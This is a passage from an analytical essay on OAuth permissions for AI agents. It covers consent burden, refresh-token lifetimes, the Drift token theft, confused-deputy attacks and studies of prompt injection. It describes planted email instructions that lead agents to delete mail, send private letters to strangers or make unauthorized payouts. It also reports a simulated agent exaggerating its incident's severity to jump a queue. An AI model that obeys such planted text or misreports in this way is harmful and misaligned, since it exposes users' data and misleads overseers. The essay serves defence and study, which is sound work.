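To estimate the burden on users, Zhu and colleagues had a language model write roughly 500 typical Gmail requests, about three months' worth. They then simulated four kinds of user. One always chose "Always allow", one always chose "Allow once", and one gave permanent permission only for reading. The fourth was a language model instructed to be security-minded.

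The reported confirmation rate ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the simulated user. Over 500 requests in three months, that is 90 to 300 questions, or about one to three a day, for Gmail alone. The range evidently leaves out the user who always chose "Always allow" and stopped seeing questions after the first few requests, because the agent then had every permission it would need. When a model played the user, asking about groups of methods led to a quarter as many questions as asking about each method.

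One question a day sounds bearable, so the fourth premise somewhat overstates the dilemma. But MiniScope achieves the lower rate by making each answer cover more. A user who lets the agent read one message lets it read all of them, and asking about each message separately would bring the interruptions back. The simulation also didn't measure the quality of the answers, since no person took part. Zhu and colleagues assume that users decide correctly, although they acknowledge that real users may approve overly broad requests.

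MiniScope's main example shows the value and the limit of asking the user for permission. A user asks the agent to answer an email about an event and approves read-only access. The email contains a planted instruction to delete it after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and MiniScope requests permission to send and delete. The user sees that something is wrong and refuses, which stops the attack but also blocks the reply, because a single request covered both sending and deleting.

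If the planted text had told the agent to send a copy of another message to a second address, the plan would have needed only permission to read and send. The user would have expected a request for permission to send and would probably have approved it. Zhu and colleagues explicitly exclude such cases from MiniScope's guarantee. MiniScope doesn't stop an agent from using another tool in the same permission group, or the same tool with different arguments. They suggest that a later version could examine the arguments in the plan to limit a Slack message to one channel, but they deliberately kept the permissions coarse to avoid overwhelming people with questions.

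### From a request to a set of scopes

MiniScope calculates the required scopes from a list of calls, which the agent produces from a request such as "accept the plumber's offer." The calculation can show that the agent's plan needs `mail:send`, but not that the plan serves the user's request.

OAuth defines no step for translating a task into scopes. The developer of a conventional application does this once, by reading the service's documentation and writing the right scopes into the code. When an agent meets an unfamiliar server in the middle of a task, no developer has done this work for that combination of task and server. Rich Authorization Requests define a structured format for the request, but the client still has to know what to put in it. Even a correctly formed request for the plumber's documents wouldn't establish whether opening them is part of the task the user had in mind.

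Tobin South, who wrote the OpenID Foundation's white paper, had proposed a way to fill the gap earlier that year in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025). South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report", from limits on resources, such as a particular folder. They consider everyday language too imprecise to enforce by itself, because a phrase like "private emails" can mean different things in different settings. They propose having a language model translate the user's wishes into formal rules about resources. The user would check the rules, and ordinary software would then enforce them.

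In one example, a user lets the agent read and write in the directories about "projectAlpha" but keeps it out of the financial folders. The model lists the project's directories in the policy and denies access to one called "financials2023". The user reviews the result and corrects it if necessary. Once the rules are in place, an attacker who misleads the agent can't open the forbidden folder. But if the project's budget is in a folder called "misc", the policy probably won't block it, and a user who skims the list won't notice the omission.

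South and colleagues didn't test the method and left the reliability of the translation to future work. PAuth has since provided some evidence by correctly translating 100 fairly clear tasks. South and colleagues also raise a harder objection, which is that formal rules suit resources that someone can list but suit open-ended tasks poorly. For the plumber task, a model could write "the last ten unread messages" into a policy straight away, but it couldn't write the reply address, which is still in an unopened email.

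A later request could at least include a reminder of its purpose. OAuth gave Alice no such reminder when her assistant asked to book a park for the picnic. Chen and colleagues want a standard way to send the reason with the request and, for important actions, a signed record of what the user approved, such as a particular park at $25. South and colleagues similarly propose a token, signed by the user, that can carry a summary of the agent's goal. Such a summary would make it easier for the user to decide whether to approve the request, but it would need its own protection because an agent that has misunderstood its task could unknowingly give the wrong purpose.

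### One consent for the whole plan

If an agent can plan a task before starting it, it can also collect its permissions then. *OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows* (Jia and Peng, 2026), a draft for the IETF, proposes this. MCP has no standard field for listing the scopes a tool requires, so clients learn them from refusals. The draft adds such a field to each tool's description. The agent gathers the scopes for every step of its plan, removes duplicates and any scope that a broader one includes, and asks the user for approval once per authorization server.

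In one of their examples, a plan reads a document, updates it and creates calendar events. If `drive.write` includes `drive.read`, the agent requests only `drive.write` and `calendar.write`. The office session would need one consent page instead of five. The agent would also find out about a missing permission before it began, so it wouldn't accept the plumber's offer and then fail to record the visit.

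The single request brings back the excess permissions that asking step by step avoids. Jia and Peng point out that the agent still holds the permission for the first step while it carries out the second and third. They recommend exchanging the token for a narrower one after each step and revoking it when the work ends. In the office session, the agent would then hold five scopes, four, three, two and one. The average of three per step is the same as under MCP's minimum approach, but the agent finishes with none instead of five. That helps with the newsletter the following morning, but during the first step the agent opens a stranger's email while holding all five permissions.

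The longer task also began with "if I'm free on Tuesday". If the user is busy, the agent has no reason to send an acceptance, add a visit or file the quote, so the user has approved three scopes unnecessarily. A client that asks step by step would never have requested them. Plans with many such branches need broad requests, and if a plan depends on the contents of an unread email, a complete list of scopes may be impossible. Jia and Peng therefore also require agents to handle later refusals. They worry that users will approve a long list without understanding it, and suggest grouping the entries by step.

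Neither proposal is a standard. In July 2026, the IETF listed the drafts by Chen and colleagues and by Jia and Peng as individual submissions, which its OAuth working group had not adopted. The materials that the IETF (2026) posted for the group's meetings that month included slides on the use cases. New versions of both drafts followed in August, still named as individual submissions, and they expire in February 2027 unless renewed. Chen and colleagues aim only to describe the problem, while Jia and Peng want their field to become part of the standard.

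They compete with many other drafts. According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), one participant in a June meeting had counted 32 drafts on agents and delegation within six months, more than anyone present could read. The chair prioritised documents the group had already adopted, and another participant complained of seeing many solutions without agreement on the problem. Dick Hardt, who edited RFC 6749, said OAuth "doesn't have the right foundation for what we need". He was advocating AAuth, an alternative protocol with three deployments at the time, and added that people for whom OAuth already works should keep using it.

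## Refresh tokens and access that outlasts the task

Jia and Peng's draft recommends that an agent revoke its token when the work ends. OAuth does not require this, which is the basis for the fifth premise, that a client's access commonly outlasts the task. The access token usually expires within about an hour, but a client with a refresh token can keep replacing it without asking the user.

### The refresh cycle

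In RFC 6749, Hardt describes the cycle like this:

1. After the user consents, the authorization server returns an access token and a refresh token. The access token in the standard's sample response lasts 3,600 seconds.
2. The client sends the access token with each request until it expires and the resource server rejects it.
3. The client sends the refresh token to the authorization server. A confidential client, meaning one that can keep a secret, such as a web application on its maker's server, must also prove its identity. A public client, such as an app on the user's laptop, can't do this reliably.
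4. The authorization server checks that the refresh token is valid and returns a new access token, sometimes with a new refresh token. The cycle then continues from step 2.

After consenting, the user takes no part in refreshing tokens, and developers hardly notice it either. According to Microsoft's *Configure token lifetime policies*, many of the company's libraries refresh access tokens as needed, so a script can run for more than an hour without changing the settings.

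The short lifetime is still useful, because a service often can't cancel an access token it has already issued. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Token Lifetime Policy* doesn't allow extensions to its one-hour limit for this reason. With an eight-hour token, the ministry would have to wait up to eight hours to shut out a thief. The ministry tells developers to use refresh tokens instead. The authorization server can refuse any refresh, so a client whose access the user has revoked can continue for an hour at most. But the server checks only whether the grant is still valid, and the refresh request doesn't show whether the agent has already answered the plumber.

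When a client uses a refresh token, it may ask for fewer scopes than the user approved but never for more, and if it names none, it gets all the approved ones. Asking for fewer doesn't shrink the grant, because any replacement refresh token must have the same scope as the old one. If the user approved both `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.send`, an agent could fetch a token for only the first and, a minute later, one for the second.

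Software from the vendor Curity works differently, narrowing the refresh token along with the access token, as Sachin Mamoru pointed out in the mailing-list thread *Evaluation of Scope Management in Refresh Token Behavior* (2024). Another participant replied that the specification was clear, whatever one vendor did. Curity's behaviour may be more useful for agents, since it lets a client give up scopes it has accumulated.

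In *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token Scope*, Parecki (2026) proposes using the standard behaviour deliberately. In one example, the user lets a client read a profile, view payments and make payments. The first access token covers only the profile. When the client needs to pay, it uses the refresh token to fetch a payment token that lasts five minutes. A new field in the server's response tells the client which scopes it can still fetch.

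Under this individual draft, an agent could open the plumber's message with an access token that can't send anything, so anyone who stole that token could only read. But if the surrounding program automatically fetches whatever permission the next tool call requires, the model can still send mail by calling the send tool.

### Four minutes of work

Suppose the user connects an agent to a mailbox at 9:00 on 1 December and the agent answers the plumber at 9:04. The first access token expires at about 10:00. How long the refresh token works depends on the mail service. *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2026), a draft from the IETF's OAuth working group, notes that OAuth 2.0 sets no rule for this and only describes refresh tokens as "typically long-lasting". The IETF's *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (RFC 9700, January 2025) recommends that refresh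 tokens expire after a period without use, but lets each authorization server choose the length of that period.

Google's support staff told a developer in *Refresh token expiration time* (Grigore, 2024) that refresh tokens for regular accounts "do not have a predefined expiration". According to a summary of Google's documentation by the integration company Unified.to, a token can still stop working, mainly if the user revokes access, the client doesn't use it for six months, or the user changes the password of an account whose token includes Gmail scopes. Google's *Using OAuth 2.0 to Access Google APIs* adds shorter limits for some special cases. Microsoft sets a default lifetime of 90 days and issues a new refresh token each time one is used.

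| | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | None for regular accounts | 90 days, renewed with each use |
| Limit without use | Six months | 90 days |
| Shorter limits | 7 days for most apps still in testing; 1 to 24 hours for cloud administration if the customer sets a session limit | 24 hours for apps that run entirely in a web page |
| User changes password | Ends access that includes Gmail scopes | Ends access for public clients if the user signed in with the password, but not for confidential clients |

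If nobody uses the agent again, its access to an Outlook mailbox ends on 1 March and its access to a Gmail mailbox on 1 June. Any use in between restarts the count, so an agent that checks for new mail every morning never comes near either limit.

Users may also be surprised that changing a password doesn't always end an application's access. Before OAuth, it cut off every application. Today, if a Microsoft user notices something odd and changes their password, an assistant that runs on its maker's server keeps its access. Signing out doesn't end that access either. The user or an administrator has to revoke it explicitly, although some kinds of password reset by an administrator also end it. Google's rules leave a similar gap. *Security Impact of GCP session length on OAuth clients* (2019) explains that changing the default length of a user's browser session doesn't affect clients that hold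 refresh tokens.

Multiplying the number of messages an agent can open by the number of days it can open them gives a rough way to compare excess scope with excess time. The table shows this product for the example mailbox of 20,000 messages, using Microsoft's 90 days.

| What the agent can open | For how long | Message-days |
|---|---|---|
| All 20,000 messages | 90 days | 1,800,000 |
| Only the ten messages the task needs | 90 days | 900 |
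| All 20,000 messages | 1 hour | 833 |
| Only the ten messages the task needs | 1 hour | 0.4 |

By this measure, access to the whole mailbox for an hour exposes slightly less than access to only the ten messages needed for three months. Shortening the grant achieves about as much as narrowing it perfectly, and is far easier. (The first figure is somewhat too low, since a long grant to the whole mailbox also covers mail that arrives later.) The measure suits theft, because the longer a token is stored, the more chances there are to steal it, but it doesn't suit a mistake or a hidden instruction during the task itself, which can do its damage in the first four minutes.

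### What rotation can detect

Access that outlasts the task creates three risks. Someone can steal the stored refresh token, the agent can misuse its leftover permissions during a later task, and the user can forget having consented, leaving a working connection that nobody monitors.

RFC 9700 focuses on theft. A refresh token is an attractive target because it represents everything the user granted to the client, whereas an access token may cover only part of that. For public clients, the authorization server must either tie each refresh token cryptographically to one installation of the client, which makes a copy useless elsewhere, or issue a new refresh token at each refresh and cancel the old one (rotation).

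Suppose a thief copies refresh token R1 from the user's laptop. Whether the agent or the thief uses R1 first, the server cancels it and issues R2. When the other one later presents R1, the server can't determine which of them is the thief, so it revokes R2 and the user has to authorize the agent again.

Rotation reveals a theft only if the agent and the thief both use the stolen token afterward. An agent that answered one plumber and never ran again won't present R1, so the thief can keep refreshing undetected. Rotation is therefore weakest for grants that have outlasted their task. The server also has to cancel the old token when it issues a new one. Microsoft leaves old refresh tokens valid and tells clients to delete them securely, so a thief's copy can keep working after the client has switched to a new token.

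Rotation has no effect on misuse by the agent itself, because the agent always presents the current token. Months later, the agent could use a permission left over from the plumber task, and the server would accept the request. The agent may also be able to do more by then, as happened when Google's Gmail server added tools for sending email.

An end date helps more with forgotten consent. Watson's draft distinguishes between how long a client may leave a refresh token unused and when the user's permission ends. In one example, the server requires a refresh at least every seven days, and the user has granted access for ten. A client that refreshes on day 7 receives a token good for three more days, after which it must ask the user again. If the client first tries to refresh on day 8, its token has already expired, although the user's permission has two days left.

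Authorization servers could already set both limits. The draft only adds a standard way to tell the client about them, so the client can warn the user before access ends. Watson suggests that fear of sudden interruptions may have discouraged services from offering end dates.

| Measure | Stolen token | Misuse in a later task | Forgotten consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Detects the theft if the client also refreshes | No effect | No effect |
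| Expiry after disuse | Little effect, since the thief can keep refreshing | No effect while the agent is in use | Ends access if the client is idle too |
| Fixed end date | Limits how long the thief has access | Limits how long the agent has access | Ends access on that date |
| Revocation after the task | Leaves no working refresh token to steal | Prevents it | Ends access at once |

Expiry after disuse depends on whether the client uses the token, which may have little to do with whether the user still uses the client. An assistant that the user abandoned in January can keep fetching new mail every hour, and in the authorization server's records it looks like an active application that the user presumably still wants.

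### The theft of Drift's tokens

In August 2025, attackers used tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft. Many companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. Google's threat intelligence group described the campaign in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). From 8 August or earlier until at least 18 August, the attackers queried companies' customer accounts, sales opportunities, user records and support cases, and exported large amounts of data. One query could return up to 10,000 support cases. The attackers then searched the exported data for passwords and for keys to other services, including Amazon's cloud.

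Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, and the outlet reported that the attackers had stolen refresh tokens as well as access tokens. The AI agent hadn't misbehaved, though the headline of CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* could give that impression by linking the attacks to a "third-party AI agent". The cause was theft, and the attackers could have done the same with tokens from a conventional program. Larsen and colleagues also found that the problem didn't come from a vulnerability in Salesforce's core platform.

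On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens, twelve days after the first known misuse. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app marketplace and, according to the security company Field Effect, later disabled every integration with Salesloft's products.

On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attackers had also taken tokens for Drift's email integration and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens too, then advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised.

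Revocation ended the attackers' access through Drift but couldn't recover the exported data, which could include passwords from support cases. Larsen and colleagues told affected companies to search their records for such secrets and replace any they found.

The incident is good evidence for the fifth premise, because the attackers could use the stored tokens whether or not Drift was doing anything for a customer at the time. It is weaker evidence that the scopes were too broad. A sales agent plausibly needs to read accounts and opportunities, so even a well-chosen grant would have exposed many of these records, though perhaps not the support cases. OAuth also limited the attackers' access in Google Workspace, where they could reach only the accounts specifically connected to Drift, not others in the same company.

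### Agents that work while the user is away

Defenders of long-lived access can reply that many agents couldn't work without it. An agent that files receipts every night can't ask for consent while the user is asleep. Watson cites travel and task managers that depend on a user's calendar or inbox and fail, perhaps unnoticed, when their access expires.

South describes a longer task in which a company's agent sets up a new employee over days or weeks. It orders hardware, creates a personnel record and enrols the employee in benefits. South considers short-lived tokens tied to a user's session "fundamentally incompatible" with such work and wants the agent to have a lasting identity separate from that of the person who started it. He also warns that an attacker who took over this identity could act across several company systems for a long time. Revoking a token wouldn't be enough, and the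 company would have to remove the agent's identity from every connected system.

Google already offers companies something similar, a service account, which belongs to the application and needs no user consent. Google tells developers not to run server jobs on a user's credentials, partly because the job will fail when the user's session ends and nobody is there to sign in again.

The reply justifies lasting access for lasting tasks. But a user who wants a mail summary every morning has no reason to let the agent keep the permission to send mail, which it needed only once, for the plumber. A client could hold two refresh tokens, a long-lived one for reading and a short-lived one for the errand. Watson mentions this option and notes that it means more tokens to manage and more approvals for the user. Google also allows only 100 refresh tokens per account and client. If an agent obtained a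 new one for every errand without revoking any, Google would eventually cancel the oldest without warning, and that could be the one for the morning summary.

The Model Context Protocol lets the authorization server decide whether to issue a refresh token, and clients must not assume that they will receive one. A client may ask for one by requesting the `offline_access` scope, if the authorization server supports it. MCP servers shouldn't include this scope in the lists of scopes they publish or require. Otherwise, a client that fell back on requesting every listed scope would also request lasting access. But a client may still add `offline_access` itself, even for a task that takes four minutes.

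### Revoking access when the task ends

For the plumber task, the agent could revoke its refresh token at 9:05, since many authorization servers have an endpoint where clients can revoke tokens. WorkOS, which sells identity software, recommends revoking tokens after suspicious activity or when a user logs out or withdraws access. RFC 9700 lets servers revoke refresh tokens automatically after events such as a password change or a logout. These events concern the account and the session, which the authorization server can observe.

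OAuth has no way to detect the end of a task, because nothing in the protocol records that a task began. The authorization request specifies a client and some scopes, the token adds a duration, and the resource server then receives a series of requests. Four minutes of activity followed by silence could mean that the agent has finished or that it is waiting for a reply.

The client has more information, but that may not be enough to tell whether the task is finished. If the plumber replies that Tuesday no longer suits him, it's unclear whether arranging another day is part of the same task. An agent that revoked its access at 9:05 would have to ask for consent again, while one that waited for a reply could hold its permissions for a week. Ending access is also partly meant to contain an agent that has gone wrong, and such an agent can't be relied on to report that it has finished.

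Frequent revocation would also be tiresome. At the request rate Zhu and colleagues simulated, an agent that gave up its access after each request would send the user to more than five consent pages a day for Gmail alone. Revocation also doesn't take full effect at once, since an access token the client already holds may work until it expires. South adds that if the agent has passed part of its authority to other agents, the revocation has to reach them too, and for some kinds of token there is no way to do this immediately.

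A simpler option is to issue no refresh token for a short errand. RFC 9700 already requires authorization servers to decide from a risk assessment whether a client should get one. With only an access token, the agent has an hour to deal with the plumber, and then its access ends even if the program has crashed or the user has forgotten about it. If the plumber writes back the next day, the client has to send the user through authorization in the browser again. The server may remember the earlier consent and shorten the process, but the user still has to be present.

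The fifth premise is therefore true of common defaults but much less true of what OAuth permits. Developers could remove most of the excess without a new standard, as with the connectors that requested more scopes than their tools could use.

South suggests credentials that allow a fixed number of operations, which would limit what an agent can do within the remaining hour. For the plumber task, that might be one search, ten opened messages and one reply. A thief or a confused agent couldn't read or send many messages, but the limit wouldn't restrict who receives the reply.

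## Confused deputy attacks on agents that hold OAuth tokens

The sixth premise is that outsiders can steer an agent through the text it reads, and so can use permissions it was granted but has not used. An outsider may, for example, try to choose who receives the agent's reply. An agent steered this way is a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. Engineers now use the term for three distinct faults in agent systems, and narrower scopes help with some much more than others.

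### The compiler that overwrote a billing file

The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it a licence to write to any file there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records because its licence covered that directory.

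Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The compiler had to accept file names in other directories, and its developers could not have known which files would later be sensitive. The code was correct until Tymshare added the licence. Agents can go wrong in the same way. An assistant that can only read mail cannot send anything for a stranger, however badly it is misled, but it can once the client adds permission to send.

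Three conditions made the compiler a confused deputy:

1. It had authority that the user lacked, namely the licence to write in its own directory.
2. The user chose what the compiler acted on by supplying a file name.
3. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to the file, but not on whose behalf it was writing.

Hardy put most of the blame on the third condition. The compiler was meant to use only the user's authority when it wrote debugging output, but it had no way to specify this. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program select one of its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two, and some authority had nothing to do with files. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that carry their own permission. A user with no right to the billing file would have had no capability for it to pass to the compiler.

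### A stranger who inherits the user's consent

An MCP server often acts as a proxy between many MCP clients and one outside service. The Model Context Protocol's security guide describes an attack on such proxies that requires four conditions. The proxy uses one fixed client identifier with the outside service, whichever client is behind it. New clients can register with the proxy automatically. The outside authorization server sets a cookie in the user's browser so that later requests can skip the consent step. Finally, the proxy doesn't ask the user to approve each client.

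Suppose the user has connected an assistant to a document service through such a proxy. A stranger registers another client with the proxy and gets the user to open a link. The document service recognises the proxy and the cookie, so it skips the consent screen. The proxy then sends an authorization code to the stranger's address, and the stranger can use the code to reach the user's documents.

This fits Hardy's conditions well, though no language model is involved. The proxy has consent that the stranger lacks, the stranger chooses where the code goes, and the document service can't tell the clients behind the proxy apart.

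Broad scopes make this attack more damaging but don't cause it. If the user had approved only reading, the stranger could only read, but would still have gained access without the user's consent. To prevent this, the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (July 2026) requires proxies with a fixed identifier to get the user's consent for each automatically registered client before contacting the outside service. It also requires the consent page to show the client's name, the scopes and the address that will receive the result.

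Some of the preconditions are common. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 7,973 live servers, of which 2,428 used OAuth, and could fully test 119 of those. Of these 119, 81 also acted as a client to another service, 114 let anyone register a client with any return address, and 72 never showed the user that address before the user approved. Zhou and colleagues did not count how many servers met all four preconditions and tested only servers with automatic registration, so these figures don't show how many MCP servers are open to this attack.

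### A token used at the wrong service

A developer can save work by having a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server accept any token a client presents and forward that token to the service behind the server. The protocol forbids this practice, known as token passthrough.

Suppose a calendar server accepts a token issued for a mail server and forwards it there. The mail server may process the request as if the calendar server had checked the token, and may log the wrong program as the source. Someone with a stolen token could use the calendar server to extract data from the mailbox. MCP's audience rule requires the calendar server to reject the token. If it needs data from another service, it must obtain a separate token from that service's authorization server.

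Narrower scopes would not fix this fault, because the missing check is on the token's audience. A server that skips that check would forward a token whether it allows reading one calendar or grants access to the whole account. Scopes only limit the damage a misused token can do.

OAuth services often rely on knowing who is presenting a token, for example to limit each client's traffic or to keep reliable logs, and forwarding the caller's token undermines this. Hardy recommended something similar, that the compiler use a reference provided by its user, but that reference works the same way whoever presents it.

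### An agent that follows a stranger's email

Prompt injection can work even when the proxy is careful and the agent sends a valid token to the right server. An agent that follows instructions in an email lets the sender influence calls to a mailbox the sender has no authority over, and the mail server can't determine whom those calls serve. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing messages designed to manipulate both people and AI assistants.

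The parallel with the compiler is imperfect. *Silent Egress* (2026) points out that a traditional deputy is uncertain about which party it is serving, whereas an agent is uncertain about what its user intended. An agent also can't ignore every request in an email. If the plumber writes "please confirm by Friday", the user presumably wants the agent to confirm. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines this kind of attack as one in which the agent follows an instruction from a source with no authority to give it and the resulting action doesn't serve the user's task.

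Tymshare's first remedy doesn't work for agents either, because a model that could choose between the user's authority and the sender's would still have to recognise whose instruction it was following. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues that language models have no built-in boundary between instructions and data, and calls them "inherently confusable". He recommends limiting what the system can do instead of relying on it to detect attacks.

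One rule he finds attractive is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Taken literally, the rule would let the agent open the ten emails but not send anything afterwards, so the user would have to send the reply to the plumber.

Broad scopes determine what an attacker can gain if a model follows the attacker's instructions, though they don't cause the model to follow them. They therefore make this attack worse too, and the problem is more serious here than for the proxy, because only the proxy's vulnerability has a complete fix.

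### One bad message among the ten

Suppose one of the user's ten unread emails contains a hidden instruction to the assistant. The table shows which calls the mail server would accept under different grants, based on Google's scope descriptions. It assumes the agent obeys the instruction and has a suitable tool.

| What the email asks for | Full mailbox access | `gmail.modify` | `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.send` | `gmail.readonly` alone |
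|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete messages permanently | Accepted | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Move messages to the trash | Accepted | Accepted | Refused | Refused |
| Send the doctor's letter to a stranger | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Refused |
| Accept the plumber's offer for the wrong day | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Refused |
| Open the doctor's letter | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

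The minimal pair of scopes stops the agent from deleting the user's mail, but not from sending out the doctor's letter. With `gmail.readonly` alone, the agent couldn't email the letter or answer the plumber, though it might still be able to send the letter out through a web browser if it had one.

A finer permission might let the agent open only the ten messages and reply only to their senders. The agent then couldn't read the doctor's letter unless it was one of the ten. But the attacker sent one of the ten, so the agent could still send the attacker the contents of the other nine.

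If the agent found the plumber's address and the user then approved a single reply to it, the attacker couldn't receive anything directly unless they had impersonated the plumber, in which case the approved address would be their own. The hidden instruction could still change the reply, for example by accepting Thursday instead of Tuesday or adding private information from another email.

Agents can also do harm within their permissions without any planted text. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, simulated two agents that each had to resolve a security incident before a deadline. Their shared role also let them interfere with each other's incident. Two kinds of check restricted each agent to its own incident, which reduced the other agent's needlessly missed deadlines from 15 and 14 in 40 runs to at most 1. But neither check detected when an agent exaggerated the severity of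 its own incident to jump the queue, because the agent was allowed to set that value.

### What agent frameworks check before a call

The software around the model could check the recipient or the amount before a call reaches the service. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, looked for such a check in the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to payments.

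All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has. Mellafe Zuvic calls this capability gating, which has little to do with Hardy's capabilities. By default, none of them checks whether the arguments of each call are authorized. They may reject an argument of the wrong type, but a correctly formatted account number passes even if the account belongs to an attacker. Developers can add approval steps or other checks themselves, and Stripe also offers keys that permit only certain kinds of action. The audit didn't cover the internals of Stripe's remote MCP server.

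Mellafe Zuvic proposes a gate called ScopeGate, which contains no language model. It allows a call only if it passes these checks:

1. The operator's policy lists the tool.
2. Each restricted argument, such as a payout account, has a value on the operator's approved list.
3. Any payment is a proper number between zero and a set maximum.
4. If the policy requires protection against repeated calls, the call comes with an identifier from a trusted source.

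ScopeGate refuses any request that doesn't pass its checks, including when a check produces an error. In a demonstration with a simulated shop, a misled model issued a request to change the payout account to an attacker's. LangChain made the change with its default settings, while ScopeGate refused because the account wasn't on the list of allowed accounts.

| Test of ScopeGate | Calls | Result |
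|---|---|---|
| Prepared attempts to get around the rules | 48 | None allowed |
| Unauthorized calls by an attacking model that saw the reasons for earlier refusals | 29, in 40 rounds | None allowed |
| Unauthorized payouts attempted by a payment agent running Latam-GPT | 10 | None allowed |
| Legitimate calls | 10 | None refused |

The samples are small. Even if the ten legitimate calls were a random sample, the result would be consistent with a wrongful refusal rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. Sample size matters less for the attacks, because the gate is ordinary code that always treats the same call the same way. The greater risk is a case its author didn't think of. An earlier version accepted the special value "not a number" as a payment amount until the prepared tests exposed the error. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) also notes that ScopeGate was evaluated on a single agent's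 calls, not on authority that one agent passes to another.

How often such a gate has to intervene depends heavily on the model. Mellafe Zuvic reports tests in which planted text presented an unauthorized action as necessary for the user's task. On average, twelve cheaper models attempted the action in 60.3% of cases and fifteen flagship models in 18.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro never attempted it. These figures count attempts in a sandbox that blocked any real damage.

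The approved list is easy to write for a shop that pays a few known accounts, but it suits the plumber task poorly because the operator can't know the reply address in advance. Mellafe Zuvic also rules out building the list from the model's output, since the text that corrupted the call could corrupt the list too. The operator would have to leave the recipient unrestricted, have the gate refuse the reply, or have a person supply the address.

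### The same request under a broad and a narrow token

Tests of agent defences usually run the agent again for each defence. The model may then try to delete a file in one run and only read it in the next, so part of the difference is chance. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, avoided this by recording a single request and replaying it under different tokens. The October study worked like this:

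1. The agent received a task, such as summarising a report, and retrieved content with a planted instruction.
2. It chose its next request once, and the test system froze the action, its target and its arguments.
3. The system submitted this request with a broad token, which had no limits on actions or targets, and with a narrow token, which permitted only those the task needed. It restored the same starting state each time.

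The 128 scenarios covered files, calendars, mail and payments. Five small open-weight models, with three to eight billion parameters, ran each scenario ten times.

| Model | Valid decisions | Requests outside the task | Carried out with broad token | Carried out with narrow token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1,280 | 636 | 454 (35.5%) | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,280 | 522 | 484 (37.8%) | 0 |
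| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,267 | 629 | 465 (36.7%) | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,277 | 154 | 133 (10.4%) | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1,270 | 113 | 113 (8.9%) | 0 |
| Total | 6,374 | 2,054 | 1,649 (25.9%) | 0 |

The models made a request outside the task in 32% of decisions, and most of these requests succeeded with the broad token. The others failed for unrelated reasons, such as naming a calendar that didn't exist. The narrow token stopped all of them without blocking any request that the task permitted. Hagverdiyev also tried two more elaborate versions of the narrow token, one that required proof of holding a secret key and one that left the decision to a separate policy program. Neither could improve on the simpler version, which had already let no requests outside the task through.

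The zeros follow almost by definition, and Hagverdiyev acknowledges that a correctly enforced limit should produce them. The study counts a request as harmful if it falls outside the task's permitted actions and targets, and the narrow token allows exactly those actions and targets. The results for the broad token are more informative because they show how often planted text led to a completed action when the token imposed no limits.

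The narrow token also permitted much less than most OAuth scopes do. In one scenario, the agent was allowed to read `inventory.csv` but tried to read `payroll.csv`. An ordinary scope for reading files would have permitted both. In a mail scenario, though, the task was to search a project mailbox, and the planted text told the agent to send a message to an outside address. The `gmail.readonly` scope would have blocked that. The study therefore shows the benefit of permissions that fit the task, but today's scopes can provide only some of that benefit.

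Hagverdiyev wrote the permissions for each task in advance, which wouldn't be possible for the plumber task. The narrow token also didn't limit how often the agent could perform a permitted action. In an early trial, an agent made the same legitimate payment twice.

Stronger models may need this protection less often. GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.3 made no request outside the task in 487 valid decisions after reading the planted text, so the tokens had no requests to block. But the planted instructions were simple, and wording can matter a lot. In Mellafe Zuvic's tests, GLM-4.7 attempted the unauthorized action in 28.3% of cases when the instruction was crude and in every case when the text presented the action as part of the user's task.

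Hagverdiyev also ran six tasks from AgentDojo, the environment on which PAuth's benchmark is based. Attacks succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with the broad token and in none of 24 with the narrow one. But the agent completed the user's task in only 5 of the broad-token runs and 6 of the narrow-token runs, and in many runs it never reached the planted text, so this test adds little to the main result.

### Private data in a public pull request

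In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated a similar attack on a real service with Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model. The company's *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a user who has connected an agent to GitHub, where developers store code in public and private repositories. Anyone can report a problem with a public repository by opening an issue.

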